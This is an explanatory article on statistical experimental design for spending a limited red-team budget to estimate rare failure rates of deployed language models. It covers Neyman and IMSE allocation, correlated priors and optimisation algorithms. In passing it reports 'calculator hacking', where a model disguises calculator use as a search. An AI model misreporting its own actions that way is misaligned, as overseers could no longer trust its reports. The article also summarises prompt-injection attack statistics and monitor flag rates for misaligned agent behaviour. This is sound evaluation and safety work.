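# Allocating a fixed budget of red-team queries to estimate rare failure rates in deployed AI models

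## What is being estimated, and how little a small budget reveals

Red teaming is the practice of testing an AI model with inputs chosen to bring out harmful or faulty behaviour. Developers do it before they release a model, and outside companies and government institutes do it too. Testers mostly look for examples of failure so that the developer can fix the cause. Estimating how often a model fails in ordinary use is a different task, and it is hard when failures are rare. Nearly every test finds no failure, each test takes resources to run and judge, and the failures that do exist tend to be concentrated in a few unusual kinds of input. An evaluator who can run only a limited number of tests has to decide how to allocate them. Statisticians call this kind of decision experimental design, and they developed much of its theory for farm trials and surveys, long before language models existed.

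### The quantities

A *probe* is one test query sent to the model, with its response labelled as failure or no failure. The *judge* is the person or program that assigns the label, such as a human reader, a script that looks for a forbidden string, or a second language model with grading instructions. Judges make mistakes, so the measured failure rate is the rate at which the judge labels responses as failures, which can differ from the true rate. The *budget*, N, is the total number of probes the evaluator can run and judge.

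The *traffic distribution* describes how often each kind of input occurs in real use of the deployed model. The evaluator sorts inputs into *cells*, which are groups of similar inputs that are each treated as a single target for probing (survey statisticians call them strata). The *cell failure rate* is the probability that a random response to an input from that cell is a failure. The *overall failure rate* is the average of the cell failure rates, weighted by traffic. If cell c has traffic share w_c and failure rate p_c, the overall rate is the sum of w_c × p_c over all cells.

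*Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), defines the same target without the cells. For a model M, an input distribution D and a yes/no check C on the output, the target is the probability that C(M(x)) = 1 when x is drawn from D. Because this probability depends on D, the same model has a different failure rate once its users start asking for different things.

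In an invented example, a deployment's traffic is divided into four cells, and the evaluator has N = 2,000 probes. Cell A might contain everyday questions, and cell D might contain unusual traffic, such as very long conversations with conflicting instructions. The evaluator knows each cell's share of traffic but not its failure rate.

| Cell | Traffic share | True failure rate | Contribution to overall rate | Share of all failures |
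| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.90 | 0.0001 | 0.00009 | 12% |
| B | 0.08 | 0.001 | 0.00008 | 11% |
| C | 0.018 | 0.01 | 0.00018 | 24% |
| D | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.00040 | 53% |
| All | 1 | | 0.00075 | 100% |

One input in 500 belongs to cell D, and that cell supplies more than half of the failures.

### One prompt many times, or many prompts once

Language models usually pick each next word at random from a weighted list of candidates, so the same prompt can get a safe response one time and an unsafe one the next. "Failure rate" can therefore mean either the chance that a given prompt gets an unsafe response on a new try or the share of prompts that can get one at all.

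The cell failure rate blends the two. Cell D's rate of 0.2 could mean that one prompt in five fails every time and the other four never do, or that every prompt fails on one draw in five. A user who sends one prompt 15 times has a 20% chance of at least one failure in the first case and a 96% chance in the second.

The difference also affects how to spend the budget. Suppose the evaluator spends 500 probes on cell D as 50 prompts with ten draws each. In the all-or-nothing cell, the nine extra draws per prompt only repeat the first, and the typical error is about 0.057. With 500 different prompts it is 0.018. In the cell where every prompt sometimes fails, the typical error is 0.018 under both plans. An evaluator who does not know which kind of cell this is therefore loses no precision by using a fresh prompt for every probe. From here on, a probe means a fresh prompt, drawn from its cell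 in proportion to how often it appears in traffic.

Research on rare failures divides along the same line. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, ask how often random decoding leads to a failure at a given prompt. Their running example is a small open model, Qwen3-8B, completing one line of code that must compare two secret tokens without leaking information through its running time. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, turn off random decoding, so each prompt has exactly one response and only the choice of prompt is random. ARC does the same in its experiments. A model that fails in one of every 100,000 responses to a given prompt is quite different from one that fails every time on one of every 100,000 prompts.

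### Why an attack success rate is something else

A red team's main result is usually its attack success rate, the share of attacks that produced a failure. In the four-cell example, a team that discovered cell D and probed only there would report about 20%, while the overall failure rate is 0.075%, about 270 times lower. Both figures are correct, but they are averages over different inputs.

Published attack rates often add a second complication by counting several attempts as one trial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document released with that model, includes a test by the red-teaming company Gray Swan. The test used 1,810 curated attacks that hide malicious instructions in material the model reads while working. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds, averaged over scenarios, was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.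 Astra's figure is compatible with a success rate of roughly 0.6% per attempt, if every attempt had the same independent chance of success, or 8.5% per attempt, if attacks always succeeded in some scenarios and never in the others.

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public table of test results, reports some of its figures per attempt. In November 2026, the chance that a single attempt from its chemical-weapons attacks would succeed was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Such figures are good for comparing two models on the same attacks. To turn them into a deployment failure rate, one would also need to know how often real users send attacks like these and how often the model fails on everything else. OpenAI gives the same caution about its own benchmark of difficult conversations, whose error rates "are not representative of average production traffic".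 Eshra and colleagues write that automated red teaming shifts sampling toward prompts that work, so its results no longer correspond to a probability under a distribution fixed beforehand.

A model that does better on attacks and other hard prompts does not necessarily fail less often in use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tested this at OpenAI across several releases in the GPT-5 series. They took the kinds of misbehaviour whose real frequency had changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next, and checked whether production prompts on which earlier models had failed predicted the direction of the change. These prompts predicted it correctly in 7 of 13 cases, which is about chance. Replaying a uniform sample of ordinary conversations predicted it correctly in 12 of the 13. Thirteen cases is a small sample,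 but the gap is wide.

### The arithmetic of rare events

The simplest way to estimate the overall failure rate is to draw N inputs at random from traffic, count the failures K and report K/N. Suppose the evaluator does this with 2,000 inputs and sees no failures. If the true rate is p, the probability of seeing no failures in N inputs is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a value very close to 3/N, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. This is the *rule of three*. For N = 2,000, it gives a 95% upper bound of 0.15%. If the true rate were higher than that, the evaluator would see at least one failure in 2,000 inputs more than 95% of the time.

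If 2,000 probes produce no failures, they rule out a failure rate of one in 500 but are compatible with one in 1,000 or one in a billion. In the four-cell example, 22% of runs find no failures. The upper bound of 0.15% is then correct, at twice the true rate, but the evaluator has no hint that cell D exists. On average, only four of the 2,000 probes land in D, and 45% of all 2,000-probe runs contain no failure from it.

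In Reichherzer and colleagues' token-comparison task, 2,000 responses from the original model typically contained no failure, and neither did 2,000 from a version fine-tuned to write secure code, so that budget was too small to show whether the fine-tuning had helped. Telling the two rates apart by direct sampling took a few hundred thousand responses.

By the same rule, an evaluator needs about 3/p probes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, or about 30,000 if the failure rate p is 1 in 10,000.

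Measuring the failure rate takes far more probes than catching a single failure. The reason involves *variance*, which is the average squared distance of an uncertain quantity from its mean. The *standard deviation* is the square root of the variance. If a probe scores 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, its variance is p(1 − p). A single probe has a standard deviation of 0.4 in cell D and 0.01 in cell A. Neyman allocation, a classical rule for dividing a budget between cells, exploits this difference. The average of n independent probes has variance p(1 − p)/n, and the square root of this is the *standard error*, the typical size of the estimate's error.

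For small p, the standard error divided by p is close to 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures. Relative precision therefore depends on how many failures the evaluator collects, regardless of the number of clean responses. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes about a million probes at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. In the four-cell example, 2,000 random probes yield 1.5 failures on average and a standard error of about 0.0006, which is 82% of the rate being estimated. Reducing the relative error to 10% would take roughly 133,000 probes.

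Direct sampling stops being an option at lower probabilities. ARC applied its estimation methods to events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, with a computing budget of about 65,000 model runs. That many direct samples would produce, on average, about 0.65 events at the highest probability and fewer than 0.0001 at the lowest.

### Prior, posterior and correlation

When a run finds no failures, K/N is zero, but nobody believes the true rate is exactly zero. One alternative is to start from a *prior*, a probability distribution over the possible rates that expresses what the evaluator believes before probing. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the results to give the *posterior*, the updated distribution. When Williams and colleagues compare rates as ratios, they replace K/N with (K + ½)/(N + 1), which is the mean of the posterior under a standard prior called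 the Jeffreys prior. For no failures in 2,000 probes, it gives 0.025%. A flat prior, which treats all rates from 0 to 1 as equally likely, gives 0.05%. Both priors are reasonable, but their estimates differ by a factor of two because, with so few failures, the estimate depends heavily on the prior.

The *normal distribution*, or bell curve, is the prior that makes the mathematics easiest. Its mean and variance determine it completely, and about 95% of its probability lies within two standard deviations of the mean. Averages of many independent results approximately follow it, but counts of rare failures do not. After one failure in 2,000 queries, the estimated failure rate and its standard error are both 0.05%, so the usual range of two standard errors either way runs from −0.05% to 0.15%, even though a failure rate cannot be negative.

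*Correlation* is a number between −1 and 1 that measures how closely two quantities move together. If the evaluator has reason to think that cells B and C fail for related causes, the prior can make their failure rates positively correlated. A high failure count in C then raises the estimate for B, and a probe in either cell reduces the uncertainty about both. Without correlation, the evaluator can learn about a cell only by probing it. This is tolerable with 2,000 probes and four cells but unworkable with 4,000 cells, since at least half of them would get no probe.

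### How developers measure rare failures now

OpenAI has used large samples to estimate the rates of rare failures. In *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), it took recent conversations from deployment, deleted the old model's last reply, had the new model write another, and had a grading model label the result. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations, and the predicted rates differed by a median factor of 1.5 from those OpenAI later saw in use. OpenAI says the method cannot measure behaviour rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages, and it leaves rarer failures to red teaming and targeted analysis.

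A bigger sample also doesn't reduce errors that have causes other than sample size. Williams and colleagues forecast that GPT-5.4 would produce 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns of "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator while presenting this as a search. The actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this 21-fold underestimate to differences between the replay environment and the live product.

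The system card for GPT-6 Astra applies the same method to a coding agent. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past tasks from its own staff and had a monitor grade each new response for misaligned behaviour on a scale from 0 to 4. Astra received 34 flags at severity 3 or above (0.063%), and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73 (0.135%). Neither received a flag at severity 4. If the tasks count as independent draws, the 95% interval for Astra's rate at severity 3 or above is about 0.043% to 0.088%, and the rule of three gives an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 tasks for severity-4 flags. Both estimates are specific to this monitor and to internal traffic, which OpenAI notes is unlike external use. With only 2,000 tasks, Astra would have been expected to receive about one flag at severity 3 or above and Sol about three, and Astra would have had a 29% chance of receiving no such flags.

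## Choosing between an average rate, a map of rates and a search for failures

An evaluator with 2,000 probes cannot replay tens of thousands of tasks as OpenAI does, so it matters which cells the probes go to. The best allocation depends on whether the evaluator wants one failure rate for the whole deployment, a separate rate for each cell, or failures to fix.

To compare these aims, suppose that the cells are independent, so that probing one gives no information about another, and that the evaluator already knows how much outcomes vary within each cell. In practice, the evaluator would have to guess this variability or estimate it from early probes.

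### One rate for the whole deployment

If n_c probes go to cell c, the share of them that fail is an estimate of p_c with variance σ_c²/n_c. Here σ_c is the standard deviation of a single probe, √(p_c(1 − p_c)). The estimate of the overall rate is the sum of the cell estimates, each multiplied by its traffic share w_c. Multiplying a quantity by w_c multiplies its variance by w_c², so the variance of the overall estimate is

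V = Σ w_c²σ_c² / n_c

The evaluator wants the smallest V for which the n_c add up to N. The standard tool for a constrained problem like this is a Lagrange multiplier. One adds the term λ(Σ n_c − N) to V, where λ is an unknown constant, and sets the derivative with respect to each n_c to zero:

−w_c²σ_c² / n_c² + λ = 0, so n_c = w_cσ_c / √λ

Since λ is the same for every cell, the number of probes in a cell is proportional to w_cσ_c. V is convex, so this allocation minimizes it, giving a variance of (Σ w_cσ_c)²/N. The rule is called Neyman allocation, after Jerzy Neyman, who described it in 1934.

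The multiplier λ is roughly the amount by which one more probe would reduce the variance. At the optimum it is equal across cells, since otherwise moving a probe from one cell to another would reduce the variance further. *TS-Neyman* (Morikawa, Pervin and Kim, 2026) uses this to place probes one at a time, each in the cell with the largest value of w_c²σ_c²/(n_c(n_c + 1)), which is the exact reduction in variance. The paper shows that this greedy rule gives the best whole-number allocation at every budget. The rule is the same as the Huntington–Hill method, which the United States uses to divide House seats among the states.

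If a probe in cell c costs k_c, Morikawa and colleagues show that the optimal number of probes in each cell is proportional to w_cσ_c/√k_c. Long conversations that cost nine times as much to run and judge would get a third as many probes, relative to the other cells. *Target-Aware Sequential Inference* (2026) includes the same rule and notes that it reduces to sampling in proportion to the target weights when costs and standard deviations are equal across cells. Sampling in proportion to traffic is therefore optimal under those conditions, but they don't hold in the four-cell example, where the standard deviation in cell D is 40 times that in cell A.

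*Position: AI Evaluations Should be Grounded on a Theory of Capability* (2025) uses Neyman allocation to divide language-model queries among benchmark questions. All questions count equally, so those on which performance varies most across rewordings get the most queries.

### The link to c-optimal design

A c-optimal design minimises the variance of the estimate of one linear combination of unknown quantities, whose coefficients c the experimenter chooses beforehand. The overall failure rate is such a combination, in which the unknowns are the cell failure rates and the coefficients are the cells' shares of traffic.

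Eftekhari, Banerjee and Ritov (2020), in *Design of c-optimal experiments for high dimensional linear models*, describe a theorem that Gustav Elfving proved in 1952. Each possible measurement corresponds to a vector x_i. To estimate a target defined by a vector c, one writes c as a combination Σ b_i x_i with the smallest possible sum of absolute coefficients |b_i|, then gives each measurement a share of the budget proportional to |b_i|. When cells are independent, a probe in cell i, rescaled to have unit variance, measures p_i/σ_i. The only way to get w_i p_i from it is to multiply by w_iσ_i, so b_i = w_iσ_i and the theorem gives Neyman allocation. When cells are correlated, many combinations give the same c, and finding the one with the smallest sum takes nontrivial computation.

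This argument does not require normally distributed outcomes. Huan, Jagalur and Marzouk (2024) point out in their survey *Optimal experimental design* that criteria of this kind generally need only the means and covariances of the observations, so they also apply to binary outcomes.

### A separate rate for each cell

An evaluator who wants a map of failure rates cares about the error in every cell. Integrated mean squared error (IMSE) averages the squared errors with importance weights v_c. For independent cells it is

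IMSE = Σ v_cσ_c² / n_c

This has the same form as V, with v_c in place of w_c², so the best number of probes is proportional to √v_c × σ_c, or to √w_c × σ_c if the importance weights are the traffic shares. *An unexpected connection between Bayes A-optimal designs and the Group Lasso* (Sagnol and Pauwels, 2018) proves the general fact behind both rules, which is that, for a fixed total number of probes, a sum of terms a_c²/n_c is smallest when the n_c are proportional to the a_c.

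The square root makes a large difference to small cells. In the overall rate, the squared error for cell D has a weight of 0.002², or 0.000004. In the IMSE, its weight is 0.002, which is 500 times larger. Errors in different cells can also cancel in an average, but not on a map.

A single formula from survey statistics covers both rules. *Model-assisted optimal allocation for planned domains using composite estimation* (Molefe and Clark, 2015) weights each region by its population raised to a power q between 0 and 2. With traffic in place of population, q = 2 gives Neyman allocation, q = 1 gives the IMSE rule and q = 0 treats all cells as equally important. Molefe and Clark suggest q = 1 as a sensible compromise in many cases.

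They also tested how much the choice matters on Switzerland's 26 cantons, whose populations range from 15,000 to 1.23 million. When all cantons counted equally, sampling in proportion to population gave 2.1 times the weighted squared error of an equal split. At q = 2, proportional sampling gave about half the error of an equal split.

### The four cells again

The rules give these designs for 2,000 probes and the failure rates in the four-cell example. The last design, for the worst cell, makes the least precise cell estimate as precise as possible. The row for plain random sampling shows the average number of probes in each cell.

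| Aim | A | B | C | D | Standard error, overall rate | Standard error, cell D | Expected failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain random sampling | 1,800 | 160 | 36 | 4 | 0.00061 | 0.20 | 1.5 |
| Overall rate (Neyman) | 1,275 | 358 | 254 | 113 | 0.00032 | 0.038 | 26 |
| Map of rates (IMSE) | 382 | 360 | 538 | 720 | 0.00049 | 0.015 | 150 |
| Worst cell | 1 | 12 | 116 | 1,871 | 0.0084 | 0.009 | 375 |

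Neyman allocation roughly halves the standard error of the overall rate. Plain random sampling would need about 7,500 probes to match it. Dividing the traffic into cells contributes very little of this gain by itself. Fixing the counts at 1,800, 160, 36 and 4 instead of leaving them to chance only lowers the standard error from 0.00061 to 0.00058.

The IMSE design moves about 900 probes out of cell A, mostly into D. Its standard error for the overall rate is 54% higher than Neyman's, but the typical error on the map (the square root of the IMSE) falls from 0.0020 to 0.0011.

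Even Neyman allocation leaves a standard error of 42% of the overall rate, although it produces 26 failures on average. About 23 of those failures come from cell D, which accounts for only half of the overall rate. Most of the remaining error comes from cell A. In 88% of runs, its 1,275 probes produce no failures, so its estimated contribution is zero. A single failure there adds 0.9/1,275, or 0.0007, to the estimate of the overall rate, nearly doubling it. Even if the whole budget went to cell A, the error from that cell would still equal 27% of the overall rate. A relative error of 10% would require about 35,000 probes under Neyman allocation, compared with 133,000 under plain random sampling.

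### The worst cell

Aznag, Cummings and Elmachtoub (2025), in *An active learning framework for multi-group mean estimation*, give a formula for a range of objectives, from minimising the total variance of the group estimates to minimising the largest variance. If all groups are equally important, minimising the total requires sampling each group in proportion to its standard deviation, σ_c. Minimising the largest variance requires sampling in proportion to σ_c², which makes the variance of each estimate, σ_c²/n_c, equal. If the variances were unequal, moving samples from a well-measured group to the worst-measured one would reduce the largest. Their follow-up, *A Complexity Measure for Active Learning in Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2026), describes minimising the largest variance as minimising the widest confidence interval. In optimal design, the same criterion applied to a model's predictions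 is called G-optimality.

When failures are rare, the rule gives cell A only one probe even though it has 90% of the traffic, and the standard error of the overall rate is 11 times the rate itself. The rule weights an error of one percentage point equally in every cell, though that error is trivial for cell D and enormous for cell A.

An evaluator who talks about bounding the worst cell may also mean setting an upper limit on the failure rate of every cell. If all cells seem likely to be clean, an equal split of the budget is the natural choice. Five hundred clean probes in a cell give a 95% upper bound of 0.6%. If the same budget were split across 100 cells, each would get only 20 probes, and the bound would rise to about 14%.

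### Searching for failures

A tester who wants as many failures as possible should send all 2,000 probes to cell D and expect 400 failures, but many of them might be the same fault. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (2026) reports tests of a car-control assistant running on GPT-5, in which an expert's review identified six types of failure. In one test, the user asked the assistant to turn off a light, shut down the climate control and "kill the fan", and the assistant refused, probably because of the slang. The developer would learn little from a hundred more refusals of this kind.

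*ProbeLLM* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) therefore suggests a score that rewards variety by counting at most m examples of each distinct kind of failure. Suppose that each of the four cells contains one kind of failure and that m is 10. Collecting ten failures takes an average of 50 probes in D, 1,000 in C, 10,000 in B and 100,000 in A. The tester would use about 50 probes on D, 1,000 on C, the remaining 950 on B and none on A, regardless of each cell's share of traffic. The probes on B would find about one failure.

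Search methods also use earlier results to choose later probes. In *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026), this helped a system that looked for errors in AI meeting assistants find 2.5 times as many failures per probe as random probing. The failure rate among these probes, like an attack success rate, is not the failure rate in deployment.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, warns against counting such probes as independent trials. An expert who sends a hundred prompts, choosing each based on the last, has run one trial. Reproducing a failure does show that the model can produce the harmful output, but clean responses cannot rule this out, however many there are.

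### Which decisions need which design

A decision to release a model usually depends on the overall failure rate, so Neyman allocation suits it. Kaur calculates how much evidence such a decision requires from the harm each kind of error would cause. Suppose that deploying an unsafe model is 100 times as harmful as an unnecessary delay, and that the evaluator initially thinks the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. The test results then have to shift the odds toward safety by a factor of 100. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means half that, 915 random probes without a failure are enough. If "unsafe" means 0.1% and "safe" is again half that, 9,204 are needed, and 2,000 would shift the odds by a factor of only 2.7. For failures so severe that one case would block the release, a search is a better use of the budget.

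Engineers who patch a model need examples of failures, which a search provides, and they need to know which faults matter most. If they rank cells by the number of failures each causes in use, they need to estimate w_cp_c, and Neyman allocation again minimises the total squared error. The IMSE design is better if they care about each cell's failure rate, for instance because traffic may change. If cell D grew from 0.2% of traffic to 2%, it would contribute 0.004 to the overall rate. The standard error of that contribution would be 0.00030 with the IMSE design and 0.00075 with Neyman allocation.

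An auditor may have to report on every cell to a stated precision. *On sample allocation for efficient domain estimation* (Choudhry, Rao and Hidiroglou, 2012) finds the smallest total sample that keeps the relative errors for each region and for the overall mean within set limits. This method avoids importance weights, but it can require a very large number of probes when failures are rare. A relative error of 50% in each of the four cells would require about 44,400 probes, 40,000 of them in cell A. A standard error of half a percentage point in each cell would require only 6,840, with 6,400 of them in cell D. An audit contract should therefore specify whether its tolerances are relative or absolute.

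### Weights for severity

Weighting cells only by traffic share counts all failures equally, regardless of severity. An evaluator can include severity by multiplying each cell's traffic share by a factor s_c. The target is then expected harm, Σ w_cs_cp_c, rather than a failure rate. It is still a single linear combination, so the same derivation gives the best design, which allocates probes in proportion to w_cs_cσ_c.

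The factors can dominate the result. *First, do NOHARM* (2025), a benchmark for medical advice from AI systems, weights mild, moderate and severe harms as 1, 8 and 24. If failures in cell D were moderate and all others mild, D's share of the 2,000 probes would rise from 113 to 649, or to 1,181 if D's failures were severe. The benchmark's developers chose these weights because they kept the ranking of models stable, which is a reasonable basis for a leaderboard but not evidence that a severe harm is 24 times as bad as a mild one.

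Critics can fairly object that such weights are value judgments and that a statistician or a company has no special authority to make them. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) quotes Google DeepMind as writing that, between the obvious extremes, whether a harm is severe "isn't a matter for Google DeepMind to decide" but one for society. The reviewers criticised the safety case for not classifying harms, and noted that they would expect specific patient outcomes in medicine or injury scales in the car industry. *AI Harmonics* (2025) relies on an ordering of severity, which is easier to agree on than numbers. But an ordering doesn't determine an allocation, because the formula depends on how much worse one failure is than another.

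Leaving out severity is also a judgment, because it sets every severity factor to 1. Molefe and Clark openly treat their weights as priorities, reasoning that a survey has many users who care about different regions.

Disagreement about the weights also reduces precision less than one might expect from the changes in probe counts. If one party thinks failures in cell D are no worse than others and another thinks they are 24 times as bad, a design based on a factor of 8 gives each a standard error only about 15% higher than a design based on their own factor would. If the evaluator publishes the results for each cell, both parties can apply their own weights to the same data.

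## Computing a design that minimises integrated mean squared error

The allocation rules for an overall rate and for a map of rates assume that failure rates are independent across cells. When the rates are correlated, the best allocation depends on the correlations as well as on each cell's variability.

### The model

Before probing, the evaluator has a best guess m_c for the failure rate of each cell c and a *prior covariance matrix* S, with one row and one column per cell. The diagonal entry S_cc is the prior variance of cell c's rate. The entry S_cj is the covariance of the rates in cells c and j, which is their correlation multiplied by both standard deviations.

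The evaluator then runs n_c probes in cell c, and the share y_c that fail estimates the true rate p_c with variance σ_c²/n_c, as before. Sagnol and Pauwels treat a more general version, in which each measurement is of a linear combination of the unknowns, and derive the best linear estimate by weighted least squares. This estimate minimises the squared distance from the data plus the squared distance from the prior guess, each scaled by its uncertainty.

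The precision of the result is easiest to write with inverses, because the information from independent sources adds up. The *information matrix* is

M = S⁻¹ + diag(n_c/σ_c²)

where diag(...) is a matrix with the listed values on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first term is what the evaluator knew beforehand, and the second is what the probes add. The *posterior covariance matrix* is the inverse, C = M⁻¹, and the estimated rates are C(S⁻¹m + diag(n_c/σ_c²)y).

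The diagonal entry C_cc is the expected squared error of the estimate for cell c, so with importance weights v_c

IMSE = Σ v_c C_cc = trace(LC)

Here L is the matrix diag(v_c), and the *trace* of a matrix is the sum of its diagonal entries. When the prior is very vague, S⁻¹ vanishes, C_cc becomes σ_c²/n_c, and the formula reduces to the one for independent cells. If L instead has entries w_cw_j, the products of traffic shares, the trace is the variance of the overall failure rate, so the same method also computes the design that minimises that variance. Statisticians call the general problem L-optimal design, and they call the version with a prior Bayesian A-optimality when L is the identity matrix.

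In *Augmenting a simulation campaign for hybrid computer model and field data experiments* (2024), Koermer, Loda and colleagues trace the criterion to a 1989 paper by Sacks, Welch, Mitchell and Wynn. That paper was about slow computer simulations, where the problem is to choose a few inputs to run and predict the output everywhere else. Koermer and colleagues note that running the simulation wherever the current prediction is most uncertain pushes runs to the edges of the input space, where they help to predict little else. IMSE avoids this because it counts the reduction in uncertainty everywhere. David Cohn developed a similar criterion for neural networks in 1994.

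### Two correlated cells

Suppose two cells each have an importance weight of 1 and a prior standard deviation of 0.02, and their rates have a correlation of 0.8. The outcome variance σ² is 0.01, which corresponds to failure rates of around 1%. The evaluator has 100 probes. Each prior variance is 0.0004, and the covariance is 0.8 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00032. The total variance before any probes is 0.0008.

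If all 100 probes go to the first cell, their average has an error variance of 0.01/100 = 0.0001. The first cell's variance falls to 0.0004 × 0.0001/0.0005 = 0.00008. The second cell gets no probes, but its variance still falls by the squared covariance divided by the variance of the observed average, to 0.0004 − 0.00032²/0.0005 = 0.000195. The two variances sum to 0.000275.

The variance under an even split is easier to compute from the sum and difference of the two rates, which are uncorrelated. Scaled to unit length, these have prior variances of 0.00072 and 0.00008. With fifty probes in each cell, both are measured with an error variance of 0.0002, and the remaining variance is 0.000157 for the sum and 0.000057 for the difference, or 0.000214 in total. The even split is better, but putting all probes in one cell still removes about two thirds of the initial variance. Without the correlation,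 the total remaining variance would be 0.00048 with all probes in one cell and 0.00027 with an even split.

Correlation also changes the estimates. Suppose the prior guess is 1% for both cells and the budget is split evenly, with 50 probes in each. If two probes fail in the first cell and none fail in the second, the formula gives estimates of 2.4% and 1.2%. The second cell's estimate rises above the prior guess even though none of its probes failed.

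### Checking that a design is optimal

The derivative of IMSE with respect to n_c shows where another probe would help most. Differentiating the inverse matrix gives a reduction per probe of approximately

g_c = (1/σ_c²) Σ v_j C_jc²

where the sum runs over all cells j. A probe in cell c is valuable if c still has large covariances with many important cells and its outcomes are not too noisy. For one whole probe, the exact reduction has σ_c² + C_cc in place of σ_c².

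With all 100 probes in the first cell, another probe there would reduce the total variance by about 0.0000010, while a probe in the second cell would reduce it by about 0.0000042, so the design is not optimal. Under the even split, both values are 0.0000014, so moving a probe would not reduce the variance.

The *equivalence theorem*, which Jack Kiefer and Jacob Wolfowitz proved in 1960, turns this into a complete test. *Design of Computer Experiments (2)* (Pronzato, 2017) states for a general criterion that a design is optimal if and only if no shift of effort toward a single point improves it. For IMSE, this means that g_c must be equal in all cells that receive probes and no larger in any cell that receives none. The second half allows some optimal weights to be zero. The theorem extends the Lagrange condition for independent cells to correlated ones.

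To tell whether a design can be improved, one only needs to check shifts toward single cells, even though a better design might differ from the current one in hundreds of cells. This is because IMSE is a convex function of the allocation, as long as the allocation can vary continuously, so any local minimum is also a global one. Any change of design is a mixture of shifts toward single cells, so if none of these shifts lowers the IMSE, no mixture of them does either.

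### Replacing whole probes with weights

Probe counts are whole numbers, however, and finding the best whole-number design is a combinatorial problem. Sagnol and Pauwels point out that it contains an NP-hard problem, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The usual approach is to replace the count n_c with a share d_c = n_c/N and allow any non-negative shares that add up to one, which makes the problem convex. Huan and colleagues note that early researchers in experimental design arrived at such continuous designs independently of the modern theory of convex relaxation.

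A cell might then receive 2.5 probes. Nobody can run half a probe, but the formula treats this allocation as a single measurement with error variance σ_c²/2.5. Mäkinen, Duncan and Helin (2026), in *Batch-based Bayesian Optimal Experimental Design in Linear Inverse Problems*, work out this interpretation for sensors in continuous space. Spreading one unit of effort evenly over B locations is equivalent to taking B independent measurements whose noise has a standard deviation √B times as large. They also prove that the expected benefit is concave in the design, which is equivalent to the error being convex.

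The relaxed problem allows every whole-number design, so its minimum is a lower bound on the IMSE of any design the evaluator could run. The evaluator can compare a design with this bound without solving the combinatorial problem. The *efficiency* of a design is the smallest possible IMSE divided by the design's IMSE.

### An algorithm

The *multiplicative algorithm* is one of the simplest ways to solve the relaxed problem. It works as follows:

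1. Give every cell an equal share of the budget, or start from any design with no zero shares.
2. Compute M from the current shares and invert it to get C.
3. Compute g_c for every cell.
4. Multiply each share d_c by g_c, then divide all the shares by their total so that they add up to one.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the largest g_c is close to the average of the g_c, weighted by the shares.

The algorithm moves budget to cells where a probe is worth more than average and away from the rest. The stopping rule guarantees a minimum efficiency for the current design, which according to Sagnol and Pauwels is IMSE/(IMSE + s), where s is N times the gap between the largest g_c and the weighted average. The table shows the algorithm on the two-cell example, starting from a poor design with 90% of the probes in the first cell.

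| Updates | Share in first cell | Total variance | Guaranteed efficiency | Actual efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90.0% | 0.000249 | 57% | 85.7% |
| 1 | 74.8% | 0.000226 | 74% | 94.5% |
| 2 | 59.9% | 0.000216 | 90% | 99.1% |
| 3 | 53.2% | 0.000214 | 97% | 99.9% |

The guarantee is conservative, but it doesn't require knowing the optimum. After three updates, an evaluator could stop, sure that no design would reduce the error by more than 3%.

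The plain update fails when the cells are independent and the prior is very vague. In that case, g_c is proportional to v_cσ_c²/d_c², so the new share is proportional to v_cσ_c²/d_c. A second update restores the original shares, and the algorithm alternates between two designs forever. Multiplying each share by the square root of g_c instead of g_c fixes this. A single update then makes the shares proportional to √v_c × σ_c, which is the IMSE rule for independent cells.

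The older Fedorov–Wynn algorithm, which Pronzato describes, repeatedly finds the cell with the largest g_c and moves a small fraction of the whole budget to it. In Sagnol and Pauwels' tests on random problems and quadratic regressions, the multiplicative algorithm generally did best, closely followed by methods that update one cell at a time. A Fedorov–Wynn method was slower and left small amounts of budget on many unnecessary points.

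### Thousands of cells

Each update inverts a matrix with one row per cell, so the work grows with the cube of the number of cells. This is manageable for a few hundred cells. For problems with many more candidate points, *Convex relaxation for IMSE optimal design in random-field models* (Gauthier and Pronzato, 2017) describes the unknown quantity with a small number of patterns. The method applies to a *random field*, an unknown quantity that varies over a space, with a *covariance kernel*, a function that gives the covariance between any two points. For failure rates, the kernel would assign a covariance to each pair of cells according to how similar their inputs are. Whether similarity between prompts gives a usable covariance is an empirical question.

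*Fast Screening Rules for Optimal Design via Quadratic Lasso Reformulation* (Sagnol and Pronzato, 2023) gives the steps for a finite set of points. One first scales the prior covariance matrix by the importance weights, forming L^½ S L^½, and computes the eigenvectors and eigenvalues of the result. Each eigenvector, once rescaled, gives a pattern φ_k that assigns a number to every cell. The failure rates' departures from the prior guess are a sum of these patterns with uncorrelated random coefficients, and the eigenvalue λ_k is the prior variance of the kth coefficient. This sum is called a Karhunen–Loève expansion. In the two-cell example, the patterns are "both rates high or both low", with eigenvalue 0.00072, and "one high and the other low", with eigenvalue 0.00008. The eigenvalues add up to the IMSE before any probes, which is 0.0008 here.

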